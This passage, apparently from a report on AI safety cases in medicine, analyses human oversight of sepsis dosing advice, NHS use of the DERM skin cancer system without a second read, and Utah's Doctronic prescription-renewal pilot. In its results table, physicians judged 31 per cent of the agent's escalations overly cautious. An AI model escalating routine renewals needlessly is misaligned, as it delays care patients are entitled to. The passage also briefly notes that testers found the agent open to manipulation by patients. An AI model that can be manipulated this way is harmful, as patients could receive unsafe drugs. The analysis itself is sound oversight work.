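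The explanations did not obviously help. The screen showed four kinds, including the patient data that had most influenced the advice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the eye movements of 19 doctors in the simulation suite. The doctors looked more at the AI's screen when the advice was unsafe, but nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation rather than the explanations. Those who rated an explanation as useful had not looked at it more. With 19 people, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the interpretability barrier in Jia's safety case rests on a ranking of the model's inputs, and the existence of a ranking does not show that it helps a doctor reject a bad dose.

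Sivaraman and colleagues found more encouraging results with 228 American critical-care physicians. In complex cases where the AI was often wrong, physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with the 31.8 per cent they would have achieved by always following the AI. The figure was 42.9 per cent with less prescriptive advice, so the form of the advice matters as well as its accuracy. The physicians did not follow the AI blindly, but these results do not establish whether they would have done better without it.

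### Who takes the blame

Adelard's warning about people who serve as "liability sinks" beside nuclear control systems applies equally in hospitals. In *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues argue that the usual arrangement reduces doctors to a "sense check" on the AI but holds them legally accountable for the result, even though they have too little understanding of how the AI reached its advice and too little practical control over it. They add that this may worsen doctors' distress after harming a patient, and that it draws doctors away from what they do best, working out with patients what those patients want.

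Tom Lawton, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli, who helped write this, had also written the 2021 safety case that counts the clinician as a barrier. The two positions are compatible only if the clinician can actually check the AI's advice.

Doctors already answer for decisions based on things they cannot check, such as blood tests, but a laboratory can test its analyser on samples of known content and tell the doctor how far to trust it. There is no equivalent reference for the right dose in sepsis. In the simulations, doctors rejected most bad advice, which is some evidence that they have real control when the advised dose is extreme. It is much weaker evidence when the advice is subtly wrong, and a doctor can hardly be at fault for missing an error that most colleagues would also miss.

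The workflow in the 2021 study is a more practical answer. The doctor has to choose a dose before seeing the AI's, so the doctor makes a real decision and the hospital has a record of what the AI changed. However, this saves no time, and Jia and colleagues expected hospitals to drop the first step once they trusted the model. Doctors would then lose this protection just as they became most inclined to agree with the AI.

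Lawton and colleagues say that better arrangements exist. Whichever one a hospital chooses, its assurance case should treat the doctor's check like any other safety barrier, giving the measured rate of missed errors and the time allowed for the check. Without these figures, the hospital has no basis for claiming that the doctor makes the system safe, and little basis for blaming the doctor when the advice is wrong.

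## DERM: discharging skin cancer referrals without a clinician

In the sepsis simulations, a doctor could still stop a bad dose. Some English hospitals now let an AI discharge patients urgently referred for suspected skin cancer without a doctor's check. The AI, DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), is an image-analysis system from the London company Skin Analytics. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 25 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, already used DERM and that a three-year rollout to all 18 trusts in South East England was starting that autumn.

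The hospitals use DERM because there is a shortage of dermatologists. Only about 6 per cent of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which technologies to use.

### What DERM does, and what the second read adds

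A photographer or healthcare assistant takes a picture of the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscope, a magnifying lens that clips onto the phone. DERM labels the lesion as melanoma, one of two other common skin cancers, one of three suspicious or pre-cancerous conditions, or benign. If the lesion has features of several types, DERM labels it as the most dangerous of them. An NHS dermatologist reviews every lesion not labelled benign. A patient whose lesions are all labelled benign can leave the urgent pathway, with advice on when to come back.

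The operating envelope excludes children, and lesions that are ulcerated, wider than 15 millimetres, hidden by hair or tattoos, or on the palms, soles, genitals or nails. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway fall outside it, according to company data that NICE cites.

Most hospitals began with a "second read", in which a dermatologist, often one working for Skin Analytics, checks each benign label and can overturn it. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas et al., 2023) covers two trusts where the second reader overturned 36 to 49 per cent of DERM's proposed discharges. Among the overturned cases, hospitals found 12 cancers that an older version of DERM had labelled benign, and none that a newer version had.

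Removing the second read moves DERM from the advice level to limited control. The hospital then has to claim that DERM rarely misses a cancer by itself, rather than together with a dermatologist, and that the photographers send it only suitable lesions.

### The approvals

DERM received a British Class IIa medical device mark in June 2022. It later received a European Class III mark, the class with the strictest scrutiny, for use without a clinician's review. Skin Analytics' *DERM makes medical history as world’s first autonomous skin cancer detection system* gives DERM's accuracy in "ruling out cancer" as 99.8 per cent, against 98.9 per cent for dermatologists. Both figures come from an analysis of melanoma only.

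NICE's committee first recommended more research, and an earlier NICE text raised concerns that automated use could miss or delay diagnoses. After formal objections, a resolution panel decided that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early assessments, and that following it would have led the committee to recommend DERM. The final guidance of May 2025 therefore lets the NHS use DERM for three years while the company collects more evidence. The panel's reason was procedural, so the change in recommendation does not show that the evidence had improved.

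NHS England, which runs the health service nationally, responded in *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, which advises hospitals to consider starting with a second read and says they can move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". According to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, NHS England clarified this guidance in December 2025 and published a toolkit for hospitals with the same advice. The company describes the guidance as recommending a move to autonomous use, although the wording only permits it. The guidance sets no numerical threshold for "local confidence", so each hospital's assurance case has to define it.

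### The argument for discharge

The top claim could be that patients whom DERM discharges are no more likely to have an undetected cancer than if a dermatologist had assessed them. The claim would cover adults with lesions inside the operating envelope.

| Claim | Evidence | Main defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Only suitable lesions reach DERM | Training records; audits of the photographs | The photographer does not recognise an ulcerated lesion |
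| DERM refers nearly all cancers to a dermatologist | Sensitivity for each type of cancer, for the version in use | Some missed cancers have not come to light yet |
| This holds for every group of patients whom DERM discharges | Results by skin type and age | Some groups have too few cancers to measure |
| A patient with a missed cancer returns in time | Discharge advice; records of later diagnoses | The patient trusts the result and ignores a change |
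| The hospital notices a decline and restores the second read | Audits; dermatologists available at short notice | Biopsy results never reach the people who monitor DERM |

The hospital also has to show that removing the second read brings a benefit, because keeping it would be safer for the patients DERM assesses.

### Why a high negative predictive value proves little

The 99.8 per cent is a negative predictive value (NPV), the share of lesions cleared by the AI that are free of the disease. It depends heavily on how rare the disease is, as well as on the test's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the test flags. Specificity is the share of harmless lesions that it clears. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas and the rest are harmless.

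| Method | Melanomas missed | Harmless lesions cleared | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call every lesion harmless | 20 | 980 | 98.0% |
| Toss a coin | 10 | 490 | 98.0% |
| Test with 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity | 6 | 686 | 99.1% |
| Test with 97% sensitivity and 70% specificity | 0.6 | 686 | 99.9% |

In this example, calling every lesion harmless would give an NPV of 98 per cent. NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), a white paper by the firm Edge Health, proposes 99 per cent as a safety standard. A test that missed six of the 20 melanomas would meet that standard.

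The safety claim therefore depends on sensitivity and on the number of cancers missed. Specificity mostly measures how much of the dermatologists' time the test saves. NPV is the probability that a discharged patient's lesion is harmless, which the patient is likely to ask about, but it applies only to clinics with the same proportion of cancers. If the number of melanomas rose from 20 to 50 per 1,000, the best test in the table would miss 1.5 per 1,000 instead of 0.6, but its NPV would fall only from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent.

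### The real-world figures

Three analyses of DERM in routine use give results for melanoma, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. Skin Analytics funded the analysis by Thomas and colleagues, who were all its employees or advisers. NHS England commissioned the white paper. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, is the newest and largest analysis, and they all work for Skin Analytics.

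| Analysis | Lesions with a known outcome | Melanomas | Sensitivity | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues, Birmingham, older version | 4,635 | 140 | 95.0% (90.0–97.6) | 99.7% (99.5–99.9) |
| Thomas and colleagues, Birmingham, newer version | 2,585 | 58 | 100% (93.8–100) | 100% (99.8–100) |
| NHS England's white paper, 2022–2024 | 33,693 | 835 | 92.9% (91.0–94.6) | 99.8% (99.7–99.8) |
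| McLauchlan and colleagues, 2023–2025 | 90,236 | 1,889 | 96.9% (96.1–97.6) | 99.9% (99.8–99.9) |

The white paper's figure of 92.9 per cent understates DERM's safety because it counts only the melanomas that DERM labelled as melanoma. DERM failed to label 59 of the 835 melanomas that way, but it sent 19 of them to a dermatologist under another suspicious label. The other 40 got no label that would lead to a review, so DERM flagged 795 melanomas, or 95.2 per cent. Of those 40, 17 were melanomas in situ, which have not grown below the top layer of skin. McLauchlan and colleagues do not define a detected melanoma, so part of the apparent improvement to 96.9 per cent may come from counting differently.

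The white paper's NPV, by contrast, is too high. Its 26,944 "negative" lesions include every lesion that DERM labelled as something other than melanoma, even those it sent to a dermatologist as another kind of cancer. If only half of the negative lesions had benign labels, the 40 missed melanomas would be among about 13,500 lesions, and the NPV for discharge would be 99.7 per cent. A discharged patient's risk of having a missed melanoma would then be about 3 in 1,000 instead of 2.

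McLauchlan and colleagues also report an NPV of 99.5 per cent (99.4–99.6) for all skin cancers. This is stronger evidence than the higher melanoma figure, because nearly 11 per cent of the lesions with known outcomes were cancers, so calling every lesion harmless would have given an NPV of only about 89 per cent. Sensitivity was 98.1 per cent for squamous cell carcinoma (97.5–98.6) and 97.9 per cent for basal cell carcinoma (97.5–98.2).

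The comparison with dermatologists is much weaker. The 98.9 per cent (98.2–99.5) comes from two published studies of 1,714 lesions in total, which the white paper chose because melanoma was about as common in them as among DERM's patients. The dermatologists in those studies saw different patients from those DERM assessed. NICE also considered two studies by Marsden and colleagues that compared sensitivity for all cancers more directly. In one, DERM detected 96.0 per cent (92.6–98.0) and dermatologists seeing patients face to face detected 93.8 per cent (90.0–96.3). In the other, DERM detected 94.0 per cent (84.7–98.1) and dermatologists working from images detected 97.0 per cent (88.7–99.5).

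NICE found nothing to suggest that DERM was less sensitive, but noted that neither study had tested for equivalence. The confidence intervals are wide enough that an important difference is still possible. In comments collected in NICE's *Diagnostics Consultation Document*, a co-author of the second study said that DERM and the dermatologists had each missed one of seven melanomas. Seven cases are far too few to compare their sensitivity for melanoma, the most dangerous of the common skin cancers.

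### Missed cancers come to light late

A biopsy confirms whether a suspicious lesion is cancer, but doctors cannot ethically biopsy every lesion that looks harmless. For lesions judged benign without a biopsy, all three analyses rely largely on a dermatologist's opinion. If DERM and the dermatologist both miss a melanoma, DERM's answer counts as correct.

Suppose there are 100 melanomas. DERM flags 95, the second reader catches three of the other five, and two patients go home undiagnosed. The hospital knows of only 98 melanomas, so it calculates DERM's sensitivity as 95 ÷ 98, or 96.9 per cent, when it is really 95. If the hospital then drops the second read, all five patients go home, and the measured sensitivity rises to 95 ÷ 95, or 100 per cent, until some of them return and are diagnosed. A high measured sensitivity in the first months of autonomous use is therefore almost worthless as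 evidence.

It is unclear how long the hospital would have to wait. The white paper found 24 lesions that came back an average of 16 months after DERM had assessed them and a dermatologist had discharged the patient. They included one melanoma and ten other skin cancers, some of which may have developed in the meantime. Thomas and colleagues reported that no discharged patient had returned with cancer, but their study lasted only 16 months, and they counted a return as a miss only if it came within six months.

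Another gap is that McLauchlan and colleagues had no confirmed outcome for 26,183 of the 116,419 lesions that DERM assessed. If only one in 1,000 of the lesions without an outcome was a melanoma that DERM had missed, its sensitivity would be about 95.6 per cent, not 96.9.

The hospital could reduce both problems by matching all discharged patients against the national cancer registry for at least two years. This would also find patients who went to another hospital. The hospital could also invite a random sample back for an in-person examination, which would give an earlier answer but take up some appointments.

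### Patients with darker skin

Thomas and colleagues had final diagnoses for only 94 lesions in people with the two darkest of the six standard skin types, including one basal cell carcinoma and one very early cancer confined to the skin's surface. DERM referred both, but a model that caught only half of such cancers would have had a one-in-four chance of doing so too. NICE also saw newer company data in which DERM missed no cancers in patients with these skin types, but considered the numbers small.

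Even with more patients, this problem will take time to solve. To show that DERM catches at least 95 per cent of cancers in this group, researchers would need to test it on 59 cancers without a miss, by the same arithmetic as for the grid agent's trials. People from Black and Asian ethnic groups account for less than 0.5 per cent of British skin cancer diagnoses, so at that rate the 9,643 cancers in the data from McLauchlan and colleagues would include fewer than 49 from these patients. DERM's operating envelope also excludes palms, soles and nails, where people with dark skin are most likely to develop melanoma.

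Skin Analytics replies that there is no evidence of worse performance, and that existing care is unequal. About a third of the more dangerous skin cancers are on routine waiting lists, and the company says Black and Asian patients are more likely to end up there. It also questions whether it would be ethical to deny patients DERM while researchers collect data. NHS England agrees that performance so far looks similar, but wants a second read for people with black or brown skin throughout the three years.

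This is a sensible compromise, and it adds fairly little work for clinicians. Skin Analytics says its software can automatically send these patients' images to a clinician, and that they are typically 2 to 4 per cent of the total. But this only works if the patient's skin type is recorded. In Birmingham recording it was optional, and it was missing for 35 per cent of lesions even with the newer version of DERM. Unless patients with no recorded skin type get a second read by default, some of those the rule is meant to protect will miss out.

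### From supervised to autonomous use

Removing the second reader doesn't change DERM's algorithm, so its sensitivity on the same images should stay the same. But the second reader also catches mistakes by other staff. The older version of DERM labelled two melanomas under the skin as benign, and a review concluded that neither lesion had been suitable for the service. Some staff had also used an unapproved lens. One clinician told NICE that healthcare assistants may not recognise an ulcerated lesion. Every lesion in McLauchlan and colleagues' data had a second read, so their results do not show how often such mistakes would harm patients in autonomous use.

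The second read also catches some cancers that DERM misses. NICE's external assessors estimated that if DERM alone detects 95 per cent of cancers, a second read raises this to about 98 per cent. Suppose a trust receives 10,000 referrals, 6 per cent of them cancers, all within DERM's operating envelope. DERM alone would miss 30 of the 600 cancers, and a second read would reduce that to 12. Skin Analytics estimates that dropping the second read at a trust of this size would save about £60,000 and 900 dermatologist appointments. On these figures, each additional cancer that the second read catches costs about £3,300 and takes about 50 appointments.

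The case for autonomy is thus what Adelard calls a trade-off argument. It succeeds if 50 appointments do more good elsewhere than finding one cancer earlier. Nobody has measured whether they do. They may well, since routine waiting lists contain many undiagnosed cancers and the cancer DERM misses may grow slowly. But NICE was unsure whether DERM would free any capacity overall, because some patients who leave the urgent pathway will join the routine one.

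NHS England told NICE that only automated use can really reduce dermatologists' workload, but that an "uncontrolled rollout" would be inappropriate. It wanted human review to continue until the main parties agreed that autonomy was safe. A clinician at one trust reported that DERM had missed six cancers among more than 12,000 patients in over two years, whereas the trust's other pathways had missed or delayed 18 diagnoses in eight months. Dermatologists also miss cancers, as the second figure illustrates, although the clinician called it anecdotal and gave no patient total for it.

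### Monitoring after launch

NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) identifies two evidence gaps that are essential to fill: how DERM affects workload and costs, and how accurate it is for people with black or brown skin. NICE wants separate data for autonomous and supervised use, either from comparing hospitals with and without DERM or from the same hospital before and after introducing it. NICE checks each year that the company is collecting the data, and may withdraw its guidance if the data are late or unlikely to fill the gaps. The company must also report new safety concerns and significant changes to DERM.

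These conditions could end DERM's use because of missing evidence, but they do not set a number of missed cancers that would end it. The plan also does not say how long to follow discharged patients. Each hospital needs its own limits and should write them down before it removes the second read.

The white paper recommends regular audits in which doctors review a sample of benign-labelled lesions as if DERM had called them high-risk. Suppose a hospital audits 1,000 such lesions. At an NPV of 99.8 per cent it should find about two melanomas, and at 99 per cent about ten. If it raises the alarm at six or more, it will detect a fall to 99 per cent about 93 per cent of the time, and it will raise a false alarm in about 2 per cent of audits when the NPV is still 99.8 per cent.

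Such an audit can reliably detect only a very large fall in sensitivity. In the earlier example, a fall from 97 to 90 per cent would raise the number of missed melanomas from about one to about three per 1,000 cleared lesions, and the audit would catch it only about 7 per cent of the time. If hospitals pooled 10,000 lesions, the same fall would raise the number missed from about nine to 29, which would be much easier to detect.

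Drift often shows up sooner in figures that need no biopsy, such as the share of lesions that DERM labels benign, the share of unusable photographs and the ages of the patients. If the share of benign labels jumps from 35 to 45 per cent in a week, staff should check the cameras without waiting to see whether cancers were missed. NICE also suggests tracking how often clinicians disagree with DERM. Once DERM discharges patients autonomously, hospitals can track this for discharges only if clinicians still review a small random sample of them.

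The findings that should end autonomy, at least temporarily, follow from the claims:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Pooled audits or registry data put sensitivity for melanoma below 95 per cent, the target that Skin Analytics set for DERM | Restore the second read at every hospital using that version |
| Several missed cancers have the same cause, such as one camera or one kind of tumour | Send all such lesions to a dermatologist immediately |
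| The software, the lens or the type of patient changes | Restore the second read until new results meet the target |
| Too many outcomes are missing to calculate sensitivity | Restore the second read, because nobody can tell whether the claim still holds |

In June, Skin Analytics (2026) announced DERM Zero, a version of DERM certified for a standard smartphone. DERM's operating envelope excludes pictures taken without a dermoscope, so if DERM Zero works without one, the results above cannot support its use. A hospital adopting it would then need a new assurance case for the images, even if much of the software were unchanged.

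Monitoring also depends on hospitals sharing their biopsy results. NHS England wants trusts to collect data with Skin Analytics, but the company tells them that NICE's evidence requirements apply only to the company and that trusts do not have to take part. According to NICE, a trust that shares its biopsy results pays £35.90 per referral instead of £38.20, a discount that may not be enough to persuade a busy department. A hospital should discharge patients without a clinician only if it shares these results.

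If DERM stops operating autonomously, someone has to be available to do the second reads. Skin Analytics expects the rollout in South East England to free 13,500 consultant hours a year, which the trusts will presumably fill with other patients. A fault in a new version could force all 18 trusts to restore second reads in the same week. The company's own dermatologists could cover one or two trusts, but the region should find out in advance whether they could cover all 18.

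## Utah's pilot of an AI agent that renews prescriptions

In Utah, an AI agent from the company Doctronic talks with patients about their health and decides whether to renew their prescriptions, whereas DERM can only place a picture in one of seven categories. Doctors approve each renewal for now, but the plan is to let the agent send renewals to the pharmacy by itself. The pilot began in January 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026), in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, calls it the first state-approved programme in the country that lets an AI legally take part in these decisions. Doctronic built the agent on a large language model, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

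### What the agent may renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the pilot's terms. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. The agent may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 191 drugs are permitted and that Doctronic left out all injectables. The list includes vitamin D, hay fever tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners.

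Patients first prove their identity online and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose from the photo and looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a service that shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed to the patient. The agent then asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.

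The agent recommends renewal if the answers fit the clinical guidelines. It must escalate the case to a doctor if they don't, if the information conflicts, or if the drug may be causing complications. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

The agreement reduces the doctors' role in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
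|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the agent has acted on it |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month, and the escalated cases every quarter |

The agent therefore works at the advice level in Phase One and moves to limited control in Phase Two. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in Phase One after seven months. In October, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) still described the reduction in oversight as a plan. The agreement ran for 12 months from its signing, and Doctronic could request one extension of up to 12 more.

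### The rules Utah relaxed

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office cannot relax a rule alone, so the state's Division of Professional Licensing is also a party to the agreement. The division promises not to act against Doctronic for letting an unlicensed system authorise renewals. It also promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI decided. This partly reverses the "liability sink" problem, because the named doctor does not answer to the licensing authority for the AI's decision.

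Utah also exempts the agent from some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Doctronic promises to log every decision for review, but a log held by the company is less useful to a patient than a record they can take to another doctor.

In return, Doctronic must tell patients that they are talking to an AI, stay within the drug list and not sell patients' data. Each month it reports how many requests the agent accepted and refused, and how often doctors agreed. It must also report complaints and any harm it learns of. Patients keep their right to sue, and the state can end the agreement at any time. Federal law still applies, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

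### Five months of results

In May the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report its percentages but not the number of cases. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The last column below shows what the percentages would mean if there had been 250 cases.

| Result | Share | Out of 250 cases |
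|---|---|---|
| The agent recommended renewal | 72% of all cases | 180 |
| The first physician agreed | 91% of those | 164 |
| The first or the second physician agreed | 97% of those | 175 |
| The agent escalated the case | 28% of all cases | 70 |
| The physician agreed with the escalation | 69% of those | 48 |
| The physician found it overly cautious | 31% of those | 22 |

The first physician accepted 91 per cent of the renewals that the agent recommended. In the other 9 per cent, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician reviewed those cases and usually considered the extra information unnecessary. Including the renewals that the second physician accepted brings the acceptance rate to 97 per cent.

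The second physician looked only at disagreements, so this step could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. In about 6 per cent of the recommended renewals, the first physician had doubts and the second did not. If the two physicians are interchangeable, a second would have questioned roughly another 6 per cent that the first accepted. On that estimate, both physicians would accept 85 per cent of the renewals, only one would accept 12 per cent, and neither would accept 3 per cent, so the two would agree with each other 88 per cent of the time. This fits the statement in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other.

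Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. In March, Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, had criticised the pilot in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) for having no plan for independent evaluation. The state has since started an independent evaluation, but its slides list it only as "initiated" and give no findings.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in the cases where its agent and the physicians disagreed, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate". This is reassuring about the pilot as it runs now, but it is weak evidence about the agent by itself, because a physician reviewed every recommendation before it reached the pharmacy, much like the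 second read used with DERM.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who refill without one may stay on outdated treatment for years.

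The state replied the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It refused to suspend the pilot because a licensed physician reviewed every renewal, and said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. It also reminded the board that its role is only advisory, and invited the board to look at the data. Fierce Healthcare reports that the two sides have since formed a joint working group.

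The state's answer is good for Phase One but does not cover the later phases, when the physician review it relies on comes too late or, for most patients, does not happen. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, fears that this review could become rubber-stamping even in Phase One, but the physicians queried 9 per cent of the renewals, which is some evidence that they were reading them.

In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) objected more specifically that agreement rates alone do not establish that the agent is safe to use independently. Before the state reduces review, the College wants independent evidence on whether the agent misses significant problems, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or works worse for some groups of patients.

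Automatic renewal may also remove a reason to see a doctor. Mello notes that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups, which may uncover problems unrelated to the drug. The agreement preserves some of these visits by limiting how many times each drug can be renewed before the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

### Whether the agent needs the full health record

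A patient may not know that their kidneys have deteriorated, or may not think to mention it. The state's AI office considered, in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, whether the agent should have to consult the patient's full health record. Surescripts shows which drugs the patient collected, but a full record may also contain laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, a recent pregnancy or a hospital letter stopping the drug.

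The memo compares three options. Option A would make the agent retrieve the record, or else make the patient attend a free video appointment. Option B would only require Doctronic to recommend one of these and to record why a patient declined. Option C would change nothing. The office chose B, for three reasons:

- The drug list already excludes the medicines for which a full record matters most.
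- Other services renew prescriptions without full records. Utah pharmacists, for instance, may give an emergency refill for 30 days, or for the quantity last dispensed.
- The pilot will produce useful data about safety and about the obstacles to sharing records.

The first reason, that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, conflicts with the rest of the memo. The memo cites statins and the diabetes drug metformin, which are both on the list, as examples of medicines for which laboratory results are relevant. It later requires up-to-date laboratory results for patients who take certain blood thinners.

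The memo weakens the second reason by conceding that an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them, while the agent has neither advantage. It also concedes that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the agent handles. The third reason justifies running a study, but the prospect of better data does not make today's renewals safer.

The office rejected Option A mainly because it could exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22 per cent of Utah adults by one estimate the memo cites. But those people could still use the agent after the free video appointment, so Option A would exclude only patients who had no retrievable record and declined the appointment. Option B is reasonable while a physician approves every renewal. The state could adopt Option A at the start of Phase Two, when physicians no longer approve every renewal.

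The memo also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and having the agent ask about bleeding before each renewal of three drugs that prevent clots. Patients on those three would see a physician at about day 90 and twice a year after that. The state's slides later listed one drug as removed and the rules for others as clarified. These changes bring back some human review for the drugs that can do the most harm, whatever phase the pilot has reached.

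### How much evidence each phase can give

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often the agent agrees with physicians and how often pharmacists escalate a renewal, but it sets no thresholds that the agent must meet. In its reply to the board, the state says that Phase One must demonstrate "consistent safety" but does not specify what results would meet that standard.

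The number of patients is small for a claim about rare harm. By the same arithmetic as for the grid agent's trials, 250 patients without a serious error would show only that fewer than about 1.2 per cent of patients suffer one. If all 1,250 patients in the first two phases were free of serious errors, the limit would fall to about 0.24 per cent. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no serious error in either phase would be 29 per cent.

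Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic checks only 10 per cent of cases in Phase Two, which is a weaker check than the agreement describes. If reviewers checked 100 of the 1,000 patients and found nothing wrong, the upper limit on the error rate from that phase would be about 3 per cent.

Sampling in Phase Three would be slow to reveal a rare problem. If the agent renewed 2,000 prescriptions a month and made a serious error in one of every 1,000, it would put two patients a month at risk. Reviewers who read 5 per cent of the renewals would come across one of these errors about every ten months, after some 20 had occurred.

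The state would make better use of reviewers' time by reducing review drug by drug. Wrongly renewing a hay fever tablet rarely does much harm, so reviewers might stop checking those renewals after a few hundred good results. They could go on reading every renewal of a blood thinner, because a mistake there can cause a fatal bleed. The state would need to write down separate pass marks for each group of drugs before the results arrive.

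### The BIG argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), by safety researchers at the University of York, proposes a template for a complete safety case. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded.

"Balanced" means the case weighs safety against other values, such as privacy, fairness and people's freedom to choose. "Integrated" means it connects ethical, organisational and technical claims so that a reader can trace one to another. One example is sepsis treatment, where a hazard at the bedside became a penalty in the model's training. "Grounded" means the case follows established safety practice by starting from hazards in a particular setting and putting most effort where the risk is greatest.

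The first of the template's four parts is an ethics argument based on four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. Its top claim is that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's choices are fairly distributed. No group should bear the risk without any of the benefit. Openness about how the system was made and how it reaches its outputs supports all four principles.

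The system argument covers everything around the model, including the staff, the other software and the organisation. It has to show that the system stays safe inside its operating envelope and when it leaves it. Habli and colleagues also want developers to study how people do the work before automating it, since this often differs from the written procedure. In Utah, such a study could have revealed that doctors use expired prescriptions to get patients to come in.

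The last two parts concern the model. A model built for a single purpose needs an argument about its data, training and tests, for which York uses AMLAS. A general-purpose model needs evidence from capability tests, independent audits and red teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave. Doctronic's agent would need both arguments, which the template lets developers link when they build a single-purpose system on a general-purpose model.

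Applied to the agent, the template gives roughly these claims:

| Part | Claim | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Patients miss fewer doses because of the agent | Bare: the state had only anecdotes after three months |
| Ethics | Benefits and risks fall fairly on different groups | Bare: the state plans to collect these data later |
| Ethics | Patients know that it is an AI and can reach a doctor | Partly supported: the agreement requires both, but there are no figures on what patients understand |
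| Ethics | A patient who comes to harm can get redress | Partly supported: patients can sue, but courts have not settled who is liable |
| System | A physician approves every renewal in Phase One | Supported by the agreement and the state's reports |
| System | The right patient gets the right drug and dose | Partly supported: there are several checks, but no published error rates |
| System | The team has found the serious hazards | Partly supported: experts vetted the drug list, but the state tightened it after launch |
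| System | Renewals stay safe with less review | Bare |
| Single-purpose model | The agent asks what a careful doctor would ask | Bare: reviewers have to judge this, but the reported results do not cover it |
| Single-purpose model | Given the answers, it decides as a physician would | Partly supported: 91 per cent agreement, from the company's own physicians |
| General-purpose model | Patients cannot easily manipulate it | Partly supported: outside testers found weaknesses, which the state thinks unlikely to harm typical users |
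| General-purpose model | It stays safe when the model changes | Bare |
| General-purpose model | It keeps within its authority | Partly supported: the state reports hard stops for controlled substances |

In its memo, the state asks Doctronic to delete a clause saying the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and to exempt renewals from its cap on damages, which is $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

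The pre-launch evidence does little to fill the gaps. In Doctronic's study of 500 urgent-care consultations, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases. But urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, whereas a renewal decision depends on what has changed since a doctor last saw the patient.

### Open-ended conversation

Doctronic's agent gathers its own information by asking questions, and it can make mistakes at that stage, before it decides whether to renew a prescription. The physicians who reviewed its decisions judged whether a renewal was appropriate "based on the information the AI had gathered", according to Fierce Healthcare, so their review could miss those mistakes.

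In a hypothetical set of 10,000 requests, 200 come from patients with a new condition that makes the renewal wrong. If the agent's questions reveal the condition 80 per cent of the time, it escalates 160 of these cases and renews the other 40. A physician who reads those 40 conversations sees nothing wrong and agrees with every renewal. The agreement rate could be 100 per cent even though 40 patients got a drug they should have stopped taking.

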